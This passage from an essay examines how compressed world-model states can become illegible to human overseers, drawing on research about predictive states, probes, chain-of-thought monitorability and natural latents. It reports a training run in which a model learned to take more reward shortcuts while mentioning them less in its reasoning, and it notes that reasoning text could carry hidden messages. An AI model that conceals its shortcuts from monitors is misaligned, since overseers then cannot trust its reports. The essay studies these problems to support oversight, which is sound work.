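To use the redundancy, one can describe every setting by weights on (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). The setting (1,1) then has the weights $-1$, $1$ and $1$. These sum to one like probabilities, but because one is negative, they form a quasi-probability distribution. They still give the right answers. The chance of a "yes" about $x$ is the weight on (1,0), which is 1, and the chance of a "no" is the sum of the other two weights, which is 0.

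Rosas and colleagues call a simulator of this kind a generalised transducer. It calculates the probability of a run as

$$p(y_0,\dots,y_t\mid a_0,\dots,a_t)=u^{\top}A^{(y_t\mid a_t)}\cdots A^{(y_0\mid a_0)}\,v,$$

where $v$ is the list of starting weights, each matrix $A^{(y\mid a)}$ updates the weights for one action and observation, and $u$ turns the final weights into a single number. An ordinary transducer with a finite memory has a formula of the same form, in which $u$ consists of ones and all the entries of $v$ and the matrices are probabilities. The generalised version requires only that the result be a correct probability for every run. In return, a smallest version is always within reach. Whenever the canonical dimension is below the number of states, a linear transformation gives a smaller model with the same interface, and efficient algorithms can find it.

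The sizes of the examples so far depend on what one counts:

| Process | States in the smallest ordinary simulator | Predictive states | Numbers in the smallest linear state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deck of 13 cards | 1,716 | 3,431 | 1,716 |
| Printer | 2 | Infinitely many | 2 |
| Mess3 | 3 | Infinitely many | 3 |
| Box | 4 | 4 | 3 |

An overseer of an ordinary simulator can ask for the list of hidden states in a particular run, such as "tray full, tray full, tray low". A simulator with negative weights cannot produce such a list. For example, it represents the setting (1,1) by giving (1,0) a weight of 1, (0,1) a weight of 1, and (0,0) a weight of $-1$. No random draw can use these weights as probabilities. An overseer can't read them as odds either, because two incompatible settings would both be certain and a third would have a negative probability. Rosas and colleagues conclude that such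 a model is opaque and that one cannot sample its trajectories.

The simulator can still run a test. The formula gives an ordinary probability for each possible next observation, so the simulator can draw an observation, update the weights and continue. The overseer gets a full record of what the agent saw, but no account of the hidden events behind it.

Negative weights also save less than they appear to. A computer that runs the box with three weights must store which of four lists of weights applies, and that takes two bits, the same as for the four ordinary settings. The same holds in general, because a computer that draws observations from what it has stored is itself an ordinary simulator and can't have fewer memory states than the smallest one. Negative weights do reduce how many numbers the state contains, which means smaller matrices and less arithmetic. This may suit neural networks,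 which store their states as lists of real numbers.

The three-number state does lose some information. Suppose an announcement is garbled, and the setting is equally likely to be (0,0) or (1,1). Averaging their rows in the first table gives 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is the same if the setting is equally likely to be (1,0) or (0,1), so an overseer can't tell from the three numbers whether $x$ and $z$ match. Four ordinary probabilities would show this. The agent can never ask both questions about one setting, so whether they match, like the position of the ace of hearts, makes no difference to anything it observes.

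How opaque the rest is depends on the choice of coordinates. One can just as well store the three numbers in the setting's row of that table, which are never negative. An overseer can read them as forecasts of the box's answers and check them by querying the box. Something similar is possible whenever the smallest linear state is finite, because the core tests of a predictive state representation describe the same state with ordinary probabilities. Negative weights then appear only in the rules for updating the state, as they did for the token on five squares. An overseer can therefore read such a state as predictions of what the agent will observe, but not as probabilities of what is producing those observations.

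Rosas and colleagues infer from their results a fundamental trade-off between a world model's efficiency and its interpretability, and they advise designers to choose a model by its purpose. They suggest bisimulation or a generalised transducer for tests that use little compute, the smallest predictive model for studying what an agent could learn about its environment, and a model that can reason backwards in time for tracing the causes of a bad outcome. The advice is sensible, but the theorems behind the trade-off concern only size and include no measure of interpretability. The researchers' case for opacity rests on the negative numbers. But the printer's smallest simulator is also its most readable, and the box's three numbers make sense as forecasts. The examples support the narrower conclusion that, below a certain size, the state can no longer describe one definite situation that the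 simulated world is in.

### Keeping only the actions one agent takes

All the reductions so far preserve the interface, so they work for any agent. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to predictive models that have to serve only one agent. These can be far smaller.

Their example is an environment with one hidden bit and an unreliable sensor. The agent can "reset", which replaces the bit with the result of a fair coin toss, or "hold", which leaves it unchanged. After either action the sensor reports the bit, with a fixed error rate, say 10 per cent. If the agent holds repeatedly, each reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by nine, and each reading of 0 divides them by nine. The odds can reach any power of nine, and each value gives a different forecast for the next reading after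 a hold. A model that allows for every possible sequence of actions therefore needs infinitely many predictive states.

Baltieri and colleagues then connect the environment to a fixed controller. It resets the bit and holds it once. If the sensor reads 1 after that hold, the controller holds once more before it resets again, and otherwise it resets at once. Since it never holds more than twice in a row, only five situations can arise:

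- The controller is about to reset, and the current value of the bit no longer matters.
- It is about to hold for the first time, and the bit is 1 with a probability of either 90 or 10 per cent.
- It is about to hold for the second time, and the bit is 1 with a probability of either 99 or 50 per cent.

The new model of the environment has these five states and a sixth, which it enters when given an action that the controller never takes at that point. It then outputs a failure symbol for that action and every later one. Baltieri and colleagues call such a model support-restricted, because it covers only the actions that have nonzero probability in the actual interaction.

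The six states are easy to put into words, so this reduction does little harm to readability, but the overseer can no longer use the model to answer what-if questions. If an overseer asks what the sensor would have shown had the controller held a third time, the model can only return a failure. Waymo's engineers rerun recorded drives with a different choice, which a model of this kind would not allow. The overseer would also need a new model whenever a retrained agent did something the old one never did.

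The method works whenever the agent and its environment form a simple enough loop. Baltieri and colleagues prove that, apart from the failure state, the restricted model never has more states than the smallest predictive model of the whole interaction, actions and observations together. But the restricted model leaves out only actions whose probability is exactly zero. Language models usually choose words at random, with every word having some chance, and for an agent like that the restricted model is the same as the full one. A designer could decide to ignore very unlikely actions, but these may be the ones a safety test is meant to find.

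Someone who only wants to run this environment is better off using the hidden bit itself, an ordinary two-state simulator that is easy to read and correct for every sequence of actions. Restriction is more relevant to predictive states that a system learns by watching an interaction. Baltieri and colleagues point out that a compact state learned from recorded runs may describe how one policy and its environment behave together, rather than how the environment would respond to other actions. An overseer who finds such a state inside a trained model should therefore check which of these it describes before trying to interpret it.

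### What trained networks arrive at

In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues reported that a neural network trained on data can learn something like the ideal states the theory describes. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in a sequence. The networks' internal activity contained the beliefs an ideal observer would hold about the hidden process, arranged in the geometric pattern the theory predicts.

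Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, extended the experiment to four processes and four types of network. One process was Mess3, whose beliefs are points in a triangle and form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. No ordinary simulator with finitely many states can generate the other three exactly. Two of them, Bloch Walk and FRDN, need only a very small quantum memory (one quantum bit for Bloch Walk), but no finite quantum memory is enough for the third, Moon. The kind of state that a generalised transducer uses can describe all three compactly, with three numbers for Bloch Walk, four for FRDN and three for Moon. "Quantum" refers here to the mathematics of the state, since the networks ran on ordinary computers and were trained on ordinary sequences of symbols.

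Besides a transformer, Riechers and colleagues trained three kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a state forward. Every network had four layers of 64 units and learned to predict the next symbol in sequences of eight. The researchers then fed each network every sequence of up to eight symbols that the process could produce and recorded its units' activity. For each network, they looked for one fixed formula of weighted sums and constants that would convert this activity into the ideal observer's belief. They measured the fit by the root-mean-square distance between the converted activity and the ideal belief, giving likelier sequences more weight.

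For comparison, they applied the same procedure to untrained networks and also tried to fit the beliefs of a simpler model that uses only the last three symbols. For Bloch Walk, that model has 64 states, as many as a layer has units, so a network would have had room to represent it.

All four types of network came much closer to the ideal beliefs than to either alternative. For Bloch Walk, the error fell by more than 80 per cent within the first 20 to 40 of 20,000 rounds of training, and it kept falling as the networks' predictions improved. Riechers and colleagues also checked whether the angles between pairs of beliefs were correct. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transformer and one of the recurrent networks scored between 0.99 and 1.00 for Mess3, Bloch Walk and Moon. The scores on Bloch Walk and Moon were between 0.36 and 0.56 when the comparison was with the three-symbol model's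 beliefs.

This is good evidence that ordinary training can lead a network to the compact predictive state, even if that state can't be interpreted as probabilities over finitely many hidden situations. A learned simulator may therefore contain no list of such situations for an overseer to find. But the conversion formula was simple, which suggests that a compact learned state isn't necessarily hard to decode for someone who knows what to look for.

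Riechers and colleagues could calculate the ideal beliefs because they had designed the processes. The developers of a video simulator for robots have no such reference to check against. The processes had only two to four symbols, and the experiments used a single random seed. The researchers fitted each final formula to all the sequences on which they measured its error, which tends to make the fit look better than it is. Untrained networks gave poor results, though, so this probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The researchers did not alter the beliefs inside a network to see whether its predictions changed accordingly, so the results don't prove that the network uses them.

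The experiments also don't show that networks keep only the smallest state. The formulas reduced the activity of hundreds of units to a handful of numbers. This shows that those numbers are present, but the rest of the activity may hold much more, including things an overseer would want to know. All four processes also run without any actions from an agent, so the experiments could not test whether a network that simulates an environment learns how the environment would respond to every action or only to the actions in its training data.

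## What it means for a state to be legible

Riechers and colleagues could turn the activity of hundreds of units into a few meaningful numbers because they had already worked out what those numbers should be. Someone who opened the same network without their formula would see only hundreds of unlabelled values. The state is the same in both cases, so legibility must also depend on who is reading it, what they want to know, which tools they have and how much effort they can spend.

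Chess notation can record any position in a line of letters and digits. A club player with a board can tell from that line within a minute whether White is in check, but someone who has never played can't. It is harder to tell whether White can force a win. The club player might not work that out in a week, though a chess program might need only seconds. The line contains enough information to answer both questions, whoever is reading it.

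To make this exact, let $Q$ be the overseer's questions, $T$ their tools and $B$ their budget of effort, such as two hours per test. Each question $q$ has a true answer $q(w)$ in the simulated situation $w$. From the state $s$, the overseer arrives at the answer $\hat q_{T,B}(s)$. The state is legible to this overseer if

$$\Pr\big[\hat q_{T,B}(s)=q(w)\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta\qquad\text{for every } q\in Q,$$

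where $\delta$ is the error rate the overseer will accept, and the probability covers the situations the test might produce.

A low overall error rate doesn't show that a state is legible. If nobody gets hurt in 98 per cent of runs, an overseer who always answers "nobody was hurt" without looking at the state will be right 98 per cent of the time. A safer test requires the same minimum accuracy separately for runs with an injury and runs without one.

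Some questions about a state have no true answer. A simulator that models the deck of cards using predictive states never assigns the ace of hearts a position, and an overseer who reads the state correctly should be able to tell that it has none. Questions also change, as when investigators ask after an accident about things nobody thought to list beforehand. A state that was legible for the old questions may not help answer the new ones.

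Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, measure the conciseness of an explanation of a neural network by its length in bits, given a background theory. The same explanation is therefore shorter for someone who already has the concepts, and a state that is legible to the engineer who built a simulator may not be legible to a regulator.

### Present, decodable, faithful or complete

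Suppose a simulator logs everything that happens in a test and encrypts the log with a 128-bit key. An overseer with the key can read any entry immediately. An overseer without it, who can do no better than try every key, has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ to try. At a billion billion keys a second, trying them all would take about ten trillion years. Yet if the encrypted log is long enough, it still determines every entry in principle, because only one key will turn it into sensible text.

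Mutual information, the measure behind sufficient statistics, doesn't measure the effort needed to extract a fact. The theory of minimal states can therefore show that a fact is absent from a state, as with the sack and the unconscious person in the warehouse, but not whether one that is present is easy to find.

Researchers often look for facts in a network by training a probe, a small model (often just a weighted sum) that estimates a variable from the network's internal activity. Training one requires examples in which the variable's value is already known, so a probe helps only with questions that somebody has thought to ask.

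An accurate probe can also mislead. A learned simulator of an office might encode which doors are locked, and a probe might read this correctly. But if the part of the network that generates the next image doesn't use this information, a simulated robot can push any door open. An overseer who reads "locked" may conclude that the robot couldn't have left the room, when in the simulation it did. One can test for this by altering the network's activity until the probe reads "unlocked" and running the same step again. If the images don't change, the simulator probably doesn't use the variable.

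A description of a model is faithful if it matches what the model actually uses to produce its output. A complete printout of a network's weights and activity is perfectly faithful, but almost nobody could answer a question from it. A written summary can be easy to read but wrong. If an overseer reads in a summary of a warehouse test that the robot stopped at the blocked aisle, when in the simulation it kept going, the overseer comes away with a false answer. That summary isn't legible by the definition above, even if it is fluent.

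Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that plausible explanations of networks are sometimes incomplete or entirely confabulated. They mention two research teams whose explanations of how the same model carried out the same task both appeared valid but described contradictory mechanisms. Among other things, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to make predictions that could fail. An overseer can apply this to a summary of a state by using it to predict what the robot's camera should show next and then checking. But the check can't test facts that make no difference to any observation, so a summary that called the sack a person would still pass.

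Legibility also differs from completeness. A metro map leaves out the streets and distorts the distances, but passengers can find where to change trains much faster with it than with a satellite photograph. Leaving out details that nobody asks about does no harm and often helps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe compression and comprehension as closely linked, since a good explanation shortens a set of observations by exploiting their regularities.

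An overseer may assume that anything missing from a state display is also missing from the environment. For example, if a display correctly shows a robot's position, speed and grip but has no field for people, an overseer may assume that the room is empty. Designers can reduce this risk by listing on the display what it doesn't track.

### What "interpretable" means in the theory of world models

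Rosas and colleagues describe their trade-off as one between efficiency and interpretability, but they use "interpretable" for properties that involve no human reader. They call generalised transducers uninterpretable because nobody can sample their hidden trajectories. When they turn to models that do favour interpretability, they consider "observable" ones, whose state one can compute from the history $h_{:t}$ of actions and observations, and "unifilar" ones, whose next state follows by a fixed rule from the current state, the action and the observation:

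$$s_{t+1}=f_t(h_{:t})\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_{t+1}=\hat f_t(s_t,a_t,y_t).$$

What these models help to interpret is mainly the agent, because they show which features of its environment it could learn in real time.

Renaming the states changes none of these properties. Suppose each of the 3,431 predictive states of the deck of cards is given its own random number from 1 to 3,431. A computer can still sample the states, compute them from the history and update them by rule, because these operations depend only on which state follows which, and with what probability. But an overseer who could previously read a state as thirteen chances of a red card now sees "2,208", which tells them nothing without the list of names. Since renaming can destroy legibility without changing the other properties, no theorem about those properties alone can establish what a human reader will understand.

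A state can also be legible without being observable or unifilar. The office printer's two-state simulator is easy to read, but it has neither property, because it randomly determines whether a job leaves the paper tray low, and the printed pages don't show the result.

The trade-off is therefore between a model's size and what a computer can do with its states. This still matters to an overseer who asks what hidden events occurred in a particular run, because no display can reveal a single hidden history if the simulator never determined one.

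### Why overseers ask about latent variables

Overseers rarely care about sensor readings for their own sake. They want to know, for example, whether a person was hurt, but a camera records only patches of colour that may be evidence of injury. Wentworth (2020) argues more generally in *The Pointers Problem* that human values depend on latent variables in people's own models of the world. For instance, people can want a stranger they'll never meet to actually be happy, which a smile doesn't guarantee.

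Wentworth imagines an AI system that learns what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is happening in an obscure country. If the pictures don't show it, the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If the pictures do show mass graves, perhaps in a news broadcast, the person ranks the world low, and the system may learn only that people prefer worlds where genocides go unreported.

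More data wouldn't necessarily help, because two situations that look alike can differ in the respect that matters. Finer detail wouldn't necessarily help either, because people care about trees, cars and other people, and they had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. An accurate model may have no matching variable, for example if someone values the happiness of ghosts. Wentworth is more hopeful about trees because they recur all over the Earth, so an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

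An overseer may want a simulator to record injuries. In a hand-built simulator, the designer can create a variable called "injured", but the name doesn't guarantee that the variable matches the overseer's concept. If the program sets it only when something hits a person above a certain speed, the record will omit injuries caused by a robot slowly crushing someone against a wall. In a learned simulator, nobody has tried to match a variable to the concept, and several variables may match it roughly while none matches it exactly.

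An overseer's problem is milder than the one Wentworth describes, though. Wentworth is concerned with systems that optimise for everything people value, whereas an overseer can begin with a list of questions about people, doors and broken glass. A variable for "door" should be easier to find than one for "good". But the list has to include anything whose loss would matter, and someone has to decide borderline cases, such as whether a bruise is an injury.

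### Readable world models as a safety strategy

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a 2023 essay, treats readable world models as a solution to the pointers problem. It supposes that researchers can read and edit an advanced AI system's model of the world, but not its goals or plans. They could then define its objective in terms of the things people care about, instead of the easily measured signals they have to use now. They could adjust the system to pursue that objective, or keep only the world model and train a new agent on it. Training a new agent has the advantage that it wouldn't inherit whatever goals the old one had formed.

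The essay gives two main reasons to expect such a model to be readable. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that efficient learners converge on the same concepts because the world favours those concepts. The other is that many parts of an AI system would need to use the world model, so its contents would need a consistent format. Once researchers had worked out the format, they could read the whole model without decoding it one concept at a time.

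The essay acknowledges that the evidence at the time was mixed. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but its answers about Rome didn't mention the tower. If the model had stored all its facts about Rome in one place, the edit should have changed those answers too.

In the discussion below the essay, one participant was very optimistic about world models with readable pointers to objects such as chairs, but very pessimistic about getting "human values" in the same way. Another pointed out that an AI system may have several ways of dividing up the same world, and that its training influences which of them it learns. In the essay's own example, it is useful to group people either by country or by profession, but nobody can recover the concept of a mathematician from a set of nationalities. A model may therefore be readable and still lack the concept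 that an overseer asks about.

A more practical objection is that forcing a world model to be more readable makes it less efficient. One participant in the discussion suggested having a language model keep its world model in ordinary language, equations and code. A respondent predicted that the wording and concepts would drift until people could no longer follow them, and that the text might come to contain hidden messages. If the designers prevented both, the record could grow to terabytes of interconnected text, and every query would produce more material than anyone could sort through. The respondent also expected queries to take orders of magnitude more computing power than the world would soon have, because each step would require a full run of the language model.

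This forecast is about a system that plans entirely over a written model of the whole world. It is a much weaker objection to a written record for a single test, and simulators for language-model agents already keep their state as text. But the point about volume applies at any scale. A record that takes a year to read isn't legible to an overseer with two hours, even if every sentence is clear.

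### Measuring legibility

The closest thing to a working measure comes from research on chain-of-thought, the text a language model writes while it works towards an answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores this text separately for legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4. "Legibility" here has the narrower meaning of how easily a person can follow the text. Gibberish scores 0, and text that is easy to follow and in the same language as the user's request scores 4. "Coverage" is whether the text contains all the reasoning that a reader with the user's expertise would need to arrive at the model's answer.

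Encoded text, such as the encrypted log, can score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if decoding it reveals every step. Confused or mistaken reasoning can score 4 for legibility, because the score doesn't measure truth. Emmons and colleagues deliberately leave out faithfulness, which they think can't be measured directly until someone can fully interpret a model's internal computation.

To check the language model that does the scoring, Emmons and colleagues damaged good examples of reasoning. Encoding the text or rewriting it in a fictional language reduced legibility to between 0 and 50 per cent of the maximum. Removing important steps reduced coverage, while the legibility of what remained often stayed high. They then scored five models from 2025 on hard problems in science, mathematics and visual reasoning. Average legibility was 97 to 100 per cent, and average coverage was 95 to 99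 per cent.

Those scores may no longer be typical. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening. Emmons and colleagues measured only how readable the reasoning is by default, and recommend separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor.

Much of this method would carry over to the state of a simulated environment. Separate scores are useful because a state with low legibility needs a better decoder, while one with low coverage needs to store more. Designers could also test a measure by damaging good states, for example by deleting the field for people and checking that the overseer can no longer answer questions about them. The rubric gives a model full marks for coverage if it states that it guessed the answer to a multiple-choice question, and a state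 that records that the ace of hearts has no position deserves the same credit. Emmons and colleagues advise checking that such guesses are rare, since a model could use the rule to cover up bad reasoning.

The rubric would need changes too. Coverage of written reasoning can be judged by whether it leads to the model's final answer, but a state has no such end point, so somebody has to list the questions it should answer. The rubric doesn't penalise length, but an overseer with a limited budget has to. The rubric also relies on problems too hard for the model to solve without writing out its reasoning. Making a test harder doesn't similarly force a simulator to store what an overseer wants to know.

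States are easier to assess in one respect, because the designer of a hand-built simulator often knows the true answers, such as where each person was standing. Overseers can answer questions from the state alone, under a time limit, and the designer can count how many they get right. This measures legibility in the full sense, including whether what overseers conclude is true, rather than how clear the text seems.

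### What happens when training penalises the record

A readable record can become less truthful if training rewards or penalizes what it contains. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

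According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

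This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty likely caused the drop. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the result and adds that Gemini models have generally been better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so the effect may not be equally strong in other models.

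The same could happen to the state of a learned simulator. If developers trained one to produce a written list of hazards and penalised it for alarming entries, it might learn to omit hazards from the list but still include them in the simulated scene. The remaining entries would be as easy to read as before. Google noticed the change because its researchers examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have seen mentions of shortcuts fall by more than half, and might have concluded that the training was working.

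## The argument from compression to illegibility, premise by premise

One can write the case that compression works against legibility as four premises:

1. A minimal state keeps only the distinctions that could change what the agent observes.
2. Some things that overseers care about make no such difference, so a minimal state omits them.
3. Minimality doesn't settle how a state encodes the distinctions it keeps, so the code need not follow human concepts.
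4. Compression removes redundancy, and readers rely on redundancy to notice errors.

The conclusion is that the smallest state that works for the agent may be one of the worst for the overseer. The premises describe different problems for the overseer. No tool can recover a fact that is missing from the state, but a better tool might recover one that is encoded awkwardly. Without redundancy, an overseer may read a wrong answer from the state and have no way of noticing.

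### What a minimal state keeps

The first premise holds for the smallest predictive model and for even smaller simulators that settle hidden facts at random. If two states gave the same forecasts whatever the agent did next, the designer could delete one and redirect its incoming transitions to the other without any agent noticing.

Rosas and colleagues treat this as an advantage. A test of a simple robot doesn't need the quantum dynamics of the whole planet, because the robot will never reach most of the planet and can't detect quantum effects in the rest.

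The premise covers everything the agent could observe, including observations it never makes. An approximate compression, such as a learned simulator, may also drop distinctions that only an unlikely action would reveal or that barely change a forecast.

What a state keeps also depends on what it has to predict. In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) arranges learned world models by what their training makes them retain. Models at one end must reproduce every pixel. Towards the other end, the state of a model such as the planning system MuZero only has to support correct predictions of rewards and the value of actions. Such a state can leave out things that the agent plainly sees. Kim sorts the purposes of world models' states into six groups, which include prediction, planning and memory but not answering an overseer's questions.

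### What it leaves out

A warehouse corridor, closed at both ends, has ten cells. Each cell is empty, holds a pallet or holds a person, which makes $3^{10}=59{,}049$ possible configurations. A robot on an overhead rail can lower its arm into any cell, and its only sensor reports whether the cell is blocked or clear. If nothing in the corridor moves, the simulator can merge all configurations with the same pattern of blocked cells, which leaves $2^{10}=1{,}024$ states. A pattern with four blocked cells covers 16 configurations, from four pallets to four people, and the state doesn't show which of the blocked cells hold people.

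A predictive model can store only what the robot's past observations imply, and it has to record each cell as blocked, clear or not yet checked. If the contents of the cells are independent, it needs 59,049 states, exactly as many as there are configurations. None of these states shows where a person is, so a shortage of states can't be the reason that information is missing.

The person drops out of the state only because they behave like a pallet. Suppose instead that people sometimes step into a neighbouring empty cell, while pallets stay put. A blocked cell that later turns out to be clear must have held a person, so people and pallets now lead to different forecasts and the simulator has to distinguish them. The exceptions are people who can't move because they are trapped, alone or in an unbroken row, between two pallets or between a pallet and the end wall. Merging only these cases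 with pallets leaves 27,280 states. The simulator would then keep track of everyone except the trapped people, whom an overseer may most want to know about.

A learned simulator may also fail to separate people from pallets, even though an exact minimal state must keep them apart. If people move about once an hour and a test lasts a minute, movement would reveal any given person in fewer than two tests in a hundred, so the simulator would gain very little accuracy by making the distinction.

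The robot behaves the same way whether the simulator stores "person" or "pallet", so the log of what it did is complete without that distinction. Suppose one blocked cell in 20 holds a person, and the log shows that the robot lowered its arm onto something 200 times. An overseer can work out that it would have hit a person about ten times, even if the state has no record of people. But this requires knowing the rate, and it gives only an average, so it can't show which of the 200 cases involved people. That information matters even though it never reaches the robot, because the purpose of the test was to protect people, who can be hit whether or not the robot can sense them.

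Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives a more careful account of valuing what one doesn't perceive. In Kosoy's example, Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa, and may never see the result. Her goal is reasonable because somebody could check whether the donation worked. Kosoy contrasts this with caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to any experiment. Kosoy therefore defines rewards only over differences that the agent could detect, and proves that, under mild conditions, for any such reward there is an experiment that gives the agent an estimate that is right on average.

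A minimal state therefore has to keep any fact that would affect the average result of an experiment the agent could run. If the robot has a loudspeaker and a microphone, the simulator must record who could answer a call, even if the robot never makes one.

By the same test, the motionless person in the corridor is in the same position as the monster, but only for the robot. An overseer who walked down the corridor would see the person at once, so there is nothing odd about caring about that person. The objection is wrong to count only the robot's experiments.

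Some outcomes happen too late for the agent to observe. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that can save its client only by stopping the bullets with its own body. Whether the client lives depends on events after the robot's last observation, and a state that only has to predict the robot's observations can omit those events. The same problem arises when a robot leaves a stove on and its test ends before the fire starts.

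A designer can restore any of these facts by requiring the simulator to predict them, which takes some extra memory. They also return if the agent receives a penalty for hurting someone, since Rosas and colleagues allow the interface to include rewards.

### How it encodes the rest

The 1,024 patterns of blocked cells fit into ten bits. An engineer would probably use one bit for each cell, but any code that gives each pattern its own ten-bit string is just as small. There are $1{,}024!$ such codes, a number with 2,640 digits. Each bit stands for one cell in only $10!\times 2^{10}$ of them, about 3.7 billion, and minimizing the number of bits does not favor these codes over the rest.

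*Constrained latent state modeling* (Quellec, 2026) makes the same distinction for learned models. Predicting well and being compact are two of the six properties that Quellec wants from a state. How the state is organised is a separate property that designers have to specify. If they don't, two training runs can meet their objective equally well but produce states with quite different structures. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes how neural networks also tend to overlay several concepts in the same set of numbers.

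Codes designed purely for shortness are often unreadable. In *Condensation* (2025), a review of Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, Abram Demski gives the example of arithmetic coding, which comes very close to the shortest possible average length. Its output is a jumble of 1s and 0s, and one usually has to decompress the whole file before doing anything else with it. Demski adds that the shortest program that produces some data need not resemble an elegant scientific theory of that data.

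The natural objection is that someone can easily rename states that have unhelpful names. This works for a small set. At a minute per state, a person could label all 1,024 patterns from scratch in about 17 hours. An engineer who shrinks a readable simulator by merging its states doesn't need to relabel them, because each merged state comes with a list of the configurations that went into it.

Working out the patterns one at a time becomes impractical as the number of states grows. A corridor of 20 cells has 1,048,576 patterns, which at the same speed would take almost nine years of full-time work. A reader who discovers that each bit stands for a cell can avoid this, because 82 bits are enough to record which cell each bit stands for and whether its 1 means blocked or clear. A typical code chosen at random has no such rule. Its shortest key is a table of about 19 million bits, and someone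 would have to work out each entry separately. So relabelling is easy only if the code already has parts that correspond to parts of the world.

And if a state consists of weights that can be negative, a label can give its forecasts but not odds over hidden situations.

The premise establishes that a minimal state can be unreadable, not that learned states are random codes. Training doesn't choose a code at random, and Riechers and colleagues needed only a simple formula to extract an ideal observer's beliefs from their networks. Experiments are needed to find out how often minimal states are unreadable.

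### What redundancy is for

A reader can usually correct a misprint in a sentence but not in a phone number, where almost any other digit would have been possible. A fully compressed state is like the phone number. If the corridor's ten-bit code uses all 1,024 strings, changing one bit produces another valid state, so a reader can't detect the error from the code alone.

Adding an eleventh bit, chosen so that the number of 1s is always even, solves this. The parity bit follows from the other ten, so a minimal state leaves it out. If one bit is wrong, the number of 1s is odd, and the reader knows there is an error somewhere. Two wrong bits keep the number even, so the reader misses them. With four extra bits instead of one, the reader can also find a single wrong bit and correct it.

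To spot errors, people mostly rely on redundancy between quantities that mean something to them. Suppose a simulated trolley coasts along a track, and its state contains its current position (4.0 metres), its position a second ago (3.5 metres) and its speed (0.5 metres per second). Any two of these numbers determine the third, so a minimal state drops one. If a fault changes the current position to 6.0 metres, the full record becomes inconsistent, because the two positions now imply a speed of 2.5 metres per second instead of the recorded 0.5. A record with only the current position and speed would show 6.0 metres and 0.5 metres per second, which looks fine.

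Demski's review describes a birdwatcher who saves ink by noting a bird's species only when it isn't a starling. This is sensible compression, but if the birdwatcher forgets to write "woodpecker", the diary records a starling and no reader can detect the mistake.

Still, this is the easiest premise to get around. Engineers routinely compress data and then add check bits, and one extra bit for every ten increases the size by only 10%. Even a minimal state need not use every string. The 27,280 states of the corridor with moving people take 15 bits each, which leaves 5,488 strings unused, so an error that produced one of them could be detected. The overseer can also find errors by comparing small states saved over time. If the overseer saves the trolley's state every second, its position should advance by half a metre each time, so a jump from 3.5 to 6.0 metres would stand out.

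Check bits protect only against damaged data, though. If a learned simulator lets a person vanish between frames, the new state is still a valid description of an empty room. To notice the error, an overseer needs redundancy in the content, such as the previous state or a separate count of the people present.

### Natural latents

There is a serious case that good compression tends to find the same variables that people use. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have had most of the concept before they heard the word. Separately trained neural networks also seem to arrive at similar representations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from this evidence and ask when one modeller can be certain that another's latent variables contain a given concept.

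Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They make identical predictions but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

$$p(x_1,x_2\mid\lambda)=p(x_1\mid\lambda)\,p(x_2\mid\lambda)\qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0.$$

The first condition, mediation, means that given $\Lambda$, neither observation gives any further information about the other. The second, redundancy, means that either observation alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$ ($H$ is the remaining uncertainty, in bits). The temperature of a gas in equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. One can measure it in any small region, and given the temperature, the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in a region some distance away.

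Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is natural, then it is a function of any latent Bob uses that satisfies mediation. Bob's latent must contain everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common, and this includes $\Lambda$ because each observation reveals it. The guarantee requires redundancy, meaning that $\Lambda$ can be recovered from either observation alone, because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, and each trivially satisfies mediation.

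A natural latent is the smallest variable that fully explains the link between a set of observations. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems that must predict with limited bandwidth to end up using such variables, in which case compression would help overseers.

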